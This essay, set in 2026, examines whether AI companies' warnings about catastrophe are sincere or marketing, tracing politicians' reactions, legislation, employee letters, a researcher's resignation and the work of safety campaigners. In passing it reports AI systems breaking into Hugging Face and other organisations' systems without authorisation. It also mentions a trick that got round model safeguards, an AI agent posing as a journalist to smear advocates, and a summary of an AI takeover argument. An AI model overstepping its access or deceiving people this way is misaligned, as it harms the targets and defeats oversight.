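On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* also quotes his complaint that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX". Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that Trump had by then pushed back against calls for safety rules three times in three days.

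Trump doesn't think AI is overhyped. In the same posts, he argued that AI and data centres could eventually do more for economic development than oil, gold or the internet, and he begged his readers not to "kill the Golden Goose". He accepts what the companies say about AI's power but not their warnings about its danger, whereas someone who had concluded that AI executives exaggerate would presumably discount both. He also argued that a slowdown would please China. Economic growth and competition with China are reasons to want AI, but they aren't evidence that it is safe.

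He wasn't simply following his voters either. In the Politico poll taken that week, 44% of his 2024 voters wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted to continue, according to The Blaze.

Vice President JD Vance was more measured. He told reporters the same day that there were "obviously risks to AI", but that so many companies begging the government to regulate them felt "a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes this to mean that large firms may want terms that favour them over competitors. It also notes that the investor Peter Thiel and other technology billionaires paid for Vance's rise. But Vance had already voiced this suspicion at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said that when a big established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether those rules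 would benefit the public or the company.

Vance's suspicion is a good reason to read a company's draft bill closely, but a much weaker reason to have no bill, because Congress could write one that the companies dislike.

### Sanders, Bannon and Hawley

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act at the beginning of September and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place, and then require federal approval before a company could deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. A court could dissolve companies that broke it, a punishment the sponsors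 call the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders believes AI is dangerous and distrusts the companies building it. In a press release carried by the Orlando Advocate (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), he said the country couldn't let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". According to the release, the companies claim to want a slowdown while they invest hundreds of billions of dollars in going faster. His office had already said that none of them had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had told customers two days earlier that it had delayed parts of Astra's development.

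Sanders cites scientists and a series of accidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup. Much of this information comes from the companies he distrusts, but it is reasonable to believe a company's admissions while doubting its promises, as the students in the 1966 experiment did with the criminal.

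Sanders and Casar also take claims about AI's power literally in their bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to a machine far more intelligent than any human. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when Astra came out. If the bill were law, a prosecutor could quote that statement, and OpenAI might have to argue in court that it was hype.

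Some employees of the companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path. The newspaper also says the bill is unlikely to pass. The midterm elections on November 3 didn't change who votes on it this year, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress hasn't passed it by the time the new members take their seats in early January 2027.

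Some on the right share this distrust. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, was due to attend the same Washington gathering as Sanders the day after Trump's posts, according to CBS News. In October 2025 Bannon had signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it, conditions that leave the companies out of the decision.

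In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. With government testing, Congress wouldn't have to decide whether to believe a company's warnings or its reassurances. A year later, according to Axios, Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face.

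A politician can support rules for AI without supporting a slowdown. MeriTalk reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said there should be "rules and guardrails" around AI but considers slowing it down an "impossible endeavor".

### Financial officials and Mythos

Officials quickly took the April warning about Claude Mythos Preview seriously. On April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting in Washington with the heads of some of America's largest banks, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems.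 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and spoke of "a sense of urgency". The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders the same week, and the Bank of England planned its own meeting.

Bruce Schneier called the launch a PR play six days after the Washington meeting. The officials may have had similar doubts, but the cost-loss rule still favoured acting. Many of the bankers were already in town for another event, so the meeting took only an afternoon, while a successful attack on a major bank could cost billions. The officials also may not have relied on the public announcement, because Anthropic had already discussed the model's hacking abilities with them.

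By May, some security experts thought the response had gone too far, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The White House was nevertheless considering rules for the release of new models. In June, Trump signed an order that set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. Taking part was voluntary, so this too was a fairly small burden on the companies.

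### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, a few days after Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company saw no way to comply except by switching off both models for everyone.

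Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the trick worked only in one narrow case, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could be made to show similar abilities. The company now had a commercial reason to make an argument close to the one its critics had made in April, that smaller models could do much of what Mythos did.

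Sacks, by then a former adviser, defended the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that this was inconsistent for a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. He wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, a government will eventually believe it.

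Perhaps the government did, but it may have had other motives. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, couldn't tell whether the export order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that it was linked to the earlier disputes. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests another explanation in its title. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders had little evidence for judging its motives.

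Whatever its motive, the order made it riskier for a company to call its own model dangerous, which could make future warnings more believable. In the earlier example, the suspect company's warning raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to only about 11%. If fear of a government order halved the company's rate of false warnings, from 80% to 40%, the same warning would raise the estimate to 20%. But the fear might also halve the rate of true warnings, from 90% to 45%. A warning would then raise the estimate to only about 11% again, and the company would not warn about more than half of the real dangers.

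### An accord and two California bills

On September 29, 2026, two weeks after Trump called the warnings a hoax, he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Under the accord, the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026).

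Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so these leaders' signatures on the accord shouldn't change many minds. Even an insincere company would sign such a promise if it hoped to avoid a law. Trump could sign without admitting that the danger was real. The external auditor is the most promising part, since a large majority of the public wants independent safety standards. But much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether the public sees the findings. A critical report that a company couldn't suppress would be far more useful than the signing ceremony. The accord may also make a law less likely if politicians treat it as a substitute.

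California is a harder case because OpenAI and Anthropic backed legislation there. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models. It would also give the developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. Supporters can argue that a company with something to hide wouldn't ask for inspectors. Critics can answer that a large company can easily afford certification and would welcome the legal protection. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, raises a similar concern about the reaction to Mythos.

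A company could back a bill that offers both inspection and protection from lawsuits for the sake of either, so its position on amendments would be better evidence of its motives. If lawmakers removed the protection or let the state appoint the auditors, a company that mainly wanted oversight should still support the bill, while one that mainly wanted protection would lose interest. OpenAI's record gives critics slightly more grounds for suspicion than Anthropic's does, because Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI may have become more worried since then, which would be understandable after Hugging Face, or it may have preferred the new bills.

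### Conviction or convenience

Some politicians have been persuaded that AI companies exaggerate danger for profit, while others already opposed regulation and found the argument useful. Both groups say much the same things, so readers can't tell from a quotation which group a politician belongs to. Politicians' earlier positions help a little, although someone can sincerely hold the same view for years, as Vance may have done.

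Cases where the hype argument conflicts with a politician's interests are better evidence of whether the politician believes it. Someone who believes the companies exaggerate should also doubt their promises about growth, but Trump doesn't. They should suspect every company that gives the same warning, but in the posts that CBS News quotes, Trump attacks only Amodei by name, although Altman and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown. They should also become somewhat less skeptical when outsiders confirm a capability, as the British government's testers did with Mythos.

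Sacks is harder to judge. He treated Anthropic's fears as a lobbying strategy in October 2025 and its model as a potential cyberweapon in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that by August he had complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He sided against Anthropic each time. But the evidence about AI hacking had become much stronger between October and June, and according to Lawfare, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the flaw in Fable's safeguards. A person can also support emergency action against one product and oppose licences for all of them.

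A law that burdens only the largest companies would be a good test of why politicians object to AI regulation. Those who worry about regulatory capture should like it, or at least dislike it less than other laws, while those who oppose regulation in general would still object. California's SB 53 came fairly close to being such a law, and Sacks complained of a "state regulatory frenzy" about two weeks after the governor signed it. He may have had other state laws in mind, but the exemption for smaller companies doesn't seem to have reassured him.

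Sanders deserves the same scrutiny. He has attacked large corporations for decades, and he called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, months before Mythos or the break-in at Hugging Face. He would probably want more control over AI companies whatever they said about extinction. His proposed pause would end once the new department had written its rules, so better evidence about safety could eventually let development resume. The ban on superintelligence is permanent regardless of test results.

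## How safety advocates separate their case from company marketing

Campaigners who fear superintelligence have a harder time than a politician like Bernie Sanders in distancing themselves from AI companies, because they use much of the same language as the companies and sometimes share staff and donors with them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". Campaigners would like people to believe in the danger even if they distrust company leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman.

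Advocates with no connection to an AI company have less reason to mislead people, but they also have less information to share. As Axios points out, the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often know about progress that nobody outside can observe.

### Two statements and who signed them

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that talk of extinction had circulated for years among researchers and on specialist forums but was too strange for most politicians. The company heads' signatures were useful then because the warning was harder to dismiss as science fiction when the people building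 AI agreed with it. But the statement did not require the companies to do anything, so their leaders could sign without giving anything up, and critics could call it free publicity.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, published the call for a ban on superintelligence that Steve Bannon signed. Hinton and Bengio also signed, along with Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a retired chairman of America's Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories in its AI Safety Newsletter.

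The 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, which is hard to see as an advertisement for companies that are spending fortunes to build it. Its weakness is that most of the signatories had no special knowledge of AI. Prince Harry's signature is evidence that the worry has spread, but not that it is justified. Hinton and Bengio, who also signed, do know the subject, but they had already warned of the danger in 2023.

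The institute also published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted a few weeks before the statement came out. Respondents were asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, and the leading answers included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. People therefore say they prefer the kind of speaker the institute recruited, but such speakers may not change more minds. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment, the choice of messenger made almost no difference.

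The survey also partly addresses whether people who doubt AI's abilities worry less. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers. People who think AI is overhyped would have lost marks for denying that it can deceive people or resist being shut down. But respondents could also lose marks for overestimating AI, such as by believing it has real emotions, so the low scorers aren't simply sceptics. The low scorers also trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, so independent speakers may appeal most to people who are already worried.

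### A letter the companies endorsed

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They also wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

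Employees who ask the government to restrain their own employer normally speak against their interests, but in this case their employers agreed with them. Amodei himself signed the appeal, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and Anthropic posted its support the same day. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes a similar post from OpenAI.

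By the updating rule, the boss's signature makes the letter weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks employees would publish such a letter 90% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The letter should raise the estimate to 33%. If the listener then learns that the boss has signed, and decides employees would publish it 60% of the time without any danger instead of 20%, the estimate should be only about 14%.

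That may be too harsh on the people who signed before the companies endorsed the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made on the day of publication, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some of them may have feared for their careers, though people who sign anonymously also risk little by signing.

| | May 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
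|---|---|---|---|
| What signatories wanted | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Both heads signed | Neither head signed | Amodei signed and both companies endorsed it |
| Immediate cost to the companies if they got it | None | The end of their most ambitious projects | Little or none |

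According to Huxiu, some academics and people in the industry suspected that leading companies wanted regulation to change the rules in their favour. Mark Zuckerberg opposed the petition the same day, although the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab had signed it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, took the signatures as proof that many employees are terrified. He also admired the letter's drafting. The organisers asked only for preparation, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat to human existence, so people with different opinions could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives examples of these differences from the signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred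 having a plan to panicking. The wording that attracted such varied signatories also made the letter easy for a company to endorse.

### Giving up money

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without promising to keep quiet, he expected it to cost him most of his wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI announced that it would not take back anyone's vested shares. He therefore lost less than he had been prepared to lose, but his sincerity should be judged by what he expected when he decided. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, according to The Hill.

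Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in a post on X that has more than 170 million views. He had been there for four months, after about three years at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, so he could have collected some by waiting until November. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He might profit from his warning if frightening talk makes all AI companies look more valuable, but he would lose money if it led to the slowdown he wanted.

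Coxon wrote in his post that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt." In the same thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports in Croatian, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in public to sound reasonable, but that he hears them express fear in private. If that is true, the companies understate their fears. This fits Mowshowitz's impression that Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, but outsiders can't check what people told Coxon privately.

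Coxon offered little to persuade listeners who believed he was sincere but still doubted the danger. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he produced no emails or examples, named no project to stop and proposed no law. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he was only saying publicly what researchers say among themselves. He objected to the race as a whole, and told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

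Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported Jacob Coxon after he resigned. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Support from colleagues would normally make a resignation more believable, but Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, which made the accuser and the accused seem to be on the same side. Hindustan Times reports that AI boosters saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in rules that would favour the biggest companies.

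Anthropic could hardly have avoided suspicion of a plot. If it had attacked Coxon, critics could have dismissed him as a junior employee with a grudge, and The Daily Wire did make much of how briefly he had worked there. Anthropic's response can't be evidence of a plot for people who would have suspected one however it responded. The resignation also put the company's share sale at risk. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks wanted the sale paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The sale eventually succeeded, but that wasn't assured in September.

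### Coxon's publicity

Later in September the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon, citing two unnamed people and a September 9 email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. That same day, Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward.

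RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats this as a damaging contradiction. Coxon had told the Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, though about ten people in a group chat had helped to spread it. An email from the following day is compatible with that, but harder to reconcile with the answer he gave Fox. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, and RedState adds that it had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to run alongside Coxon's. If so, somebody there probably knew about the announcement beforehand. But Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* also lists Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of AI hype, among the firm's clients.

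A publicist working for Yudkowsky's side is promoting a campaign against the AI companies, not promoting Claude. But much of Coxon's appeal was that he seemed to be acting alone, and Friestad and Wright's theory of persuasion suggests that learning about a publicist can change how people interpret the whole story.

Alex Kantrowitz's point that whistleblowers can profit from speaking out certainly applies to Coxon, who was on CNN, CBS and Fox News within days. But Coxon could not have expected that much attention. According to Lichtenberg, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. When Coxon resigned, he was certain to lose his shares and unlikely to become famous. The next person to resign will know how much attention it can bring, so resigning will be slightly weaker evidence of sincerity.

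The number of views doesn't show that people believed Coxon. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. He also points out that Americans had turned against data centres months earlier, so Coxon had a receptive audience. Polls that asked the same questions before and after September found little change in general opinion about AI. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who know about the shares find Coxon more convincing.

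### Arguments that don't depend on today's products

Someone who thinks ChatGPT is useless could still accept the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't design an AI system's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system does well in training, without knowing what most of the numbers mean.
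2. Good behaviour in training doesn't settle what a system will pursue once it has more options. Evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.
3. A machine far more capable than humanity, pursuing some goal of its own, would want resources that people need to live, and it would win.
4. People would get no second attempt.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. They argue that the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone if built is close to 1, however likely it is to be built. A reader who is 95% convinced by them, but thinks there is only a 1% chance of superintelligence in the next twenty years, should put the risk over that period at just under 1%, which is still a lot for the death of everyone.

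Yudkowsky and Soares want people to believe much more than this, however. Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to agree to halt development, and to make that seem urgent it has to argue that superintelligence may be near. The most striking evidence that it may be near comes from the companies' newest models, so the doubts about company tests apply to it too. Critics such as Richard Seymour also reject the second step, because they don't think language models have goals.

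The only measurement of the argument's effect on an audience seems to be the survey at Soares's Harvard event, which had no control group.

### Campaigning against the companies

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, protests outside AI companies' offices and wants a global treaty to pause the development of frontier models. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Both groups can answer the marketing charge by pointing to their demands, since marketing doesn't usually involve asking governments to stop a company from making its product. After Coxon's resignation, PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, told supporters that this was "the kind of chance we have dreamed of", according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

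The AI researcher David Krueger gave Canadian MPs a more direct answer. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he called the idea that talk of extinction is a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old and he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He conceded that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mostly scared of what they were building and wanted someone to step in and defuse the race. His concession makes the answer more convincing, because the long history of these concerns can't show that companies don't exploit them now.

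These groups still use the companies' statements in their argument. ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to support a statement that began by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Sanders did something similar after Coxon's resignation, when he wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity. Both treat the companies' warnings as admissions. That works on people who think the executives are sincere, but anyone who thinks the warnings are advertising will think the same when advocates repeat them.

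PauseAI can also point to the hostility it attracts. In February 2026 it received questions about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" from Michael Chen, a fictitious journalist at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* relays a report that Chen was an AI agent and that ownership appears to trace back to OpenAI.

The evidence in Tom's Hardware is more indirect. People had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and about half of those shares came from Patrick Hynes, the head of a public relations firm whose clients include a consultancy. The consultancy's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million political fund. A couple of posts on X are weak evidence of a connection, but the fund itself is better evidence against the marketing charge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to finance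 it, and it backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. His funding would make little sense if the industry were stirring up fear to get strict rules.

### Pooling the evidence

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts summarise research on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. Around thirty governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

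The writers don't recommend policies. They describe disagreements as well as findings, including the wide range of opinion on whether people could lose control of AI, and they cover harms from unreliable systems as well as powerful ones. This makes their work unlike most advertisements. The Bryson Gillette survey found that Americans prefer university researchers and international bodies to most other sources, which suggests that they would also trust the people involved.

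However, a summary can only be as independent as the research behind it, and much of the research on the newest models consists of the developers' own system cards. A company test is still a single piece of evidence even if a hundred experts cite it. The report also takes months to write and review, and the 2026 edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. No published study seems to have measured whether reading or hearing about the report makes people more likely to believe a warning.

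### Dates, percentages and corrections

Coxon's warning gave a date, the end of the decade, but didn't say how likely people in the industry think extinction is by then. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next ten years, up to 2036. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he also stressed that current models pose little risk. Anyone who remembers the two statements as "a 10% chance by 2030" is remembering a prediction that neither man made, and people may hold it against both of them if 2030 passes without a catastrophe.

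Some advocates try to avoid sounding like company marketing. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when superintelligence will arrive, arguing that one can sometimes predict where a process will end without knowing how long it will take. They are less cautious about the outcome, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by AI company employees, gives neither a date nor a percentage.

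Vague warnings are safer for the speaker but harder for others to check. LeClerc's experiment with icy roads supports giving people a number. But a forecaster can test a 25% chance of frost against hundreds of past nights, and Hubinger has no comparable record for testing an estimate of extinction risk.

Advocates have also corrected themselves in public. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing. In 2000, Yudkowsky set up the organisation that became MIRI, aiming to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He later wrote at length about how foolish he had been to assume it would be kind.

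Someone who admits mistakes is probably more honest than someone who never does, so these corrections should make the speakers somewhat more believable. They also give critics a list of failed predictions. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is stronger when the public hears warnings about AI.

### Shared donors and careers

Safety advocates and AI companies have long been connected. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind find funding and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic, and his foundation has supported the Center for AI Safety and many similar groups.

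People also move between AI companies and outside safety groups. Joe Benton, who was on the British mathematics team with Coxon as a teenager, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, according to Hindustan Times. In his twenties, Coxon went to rooftop parties in London with a man who now leads Anthropic's testing for national security threats. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before resigning, Coxon met Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was the right decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Berkeley event where Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, spoke to online video makers about spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

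People who worry about AI read the same books, take jobs where they think they can help, and give money to their friends' projects. This doesn't require a conspiracy, but it makes their warnings less independent than they look. For example, a listener might think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, then hear warnings from two credible people, each of whom would warn 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. If the two reached their conclusions separately, the listener's estimate should rise to 69%. If the second merely picked up the belief from the first, the estimate should be 33%, the same as after one warning. Most real cases lie in between, and an outsider can't easily tell where.

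Anthropic's share sale could tie safety advocates more closely to the company. Amodei has written that the company's co-founders intend to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of it may well go to groups that work on AI safety. If a group that depended on Anthropic shares for funding called for Anthropic to stop training new models, it would be arguing against its own financial interest, which should make people more willing to believe it. The group would have trouble convincing people that it was independent if it asked only for rules Anthropic already supports.
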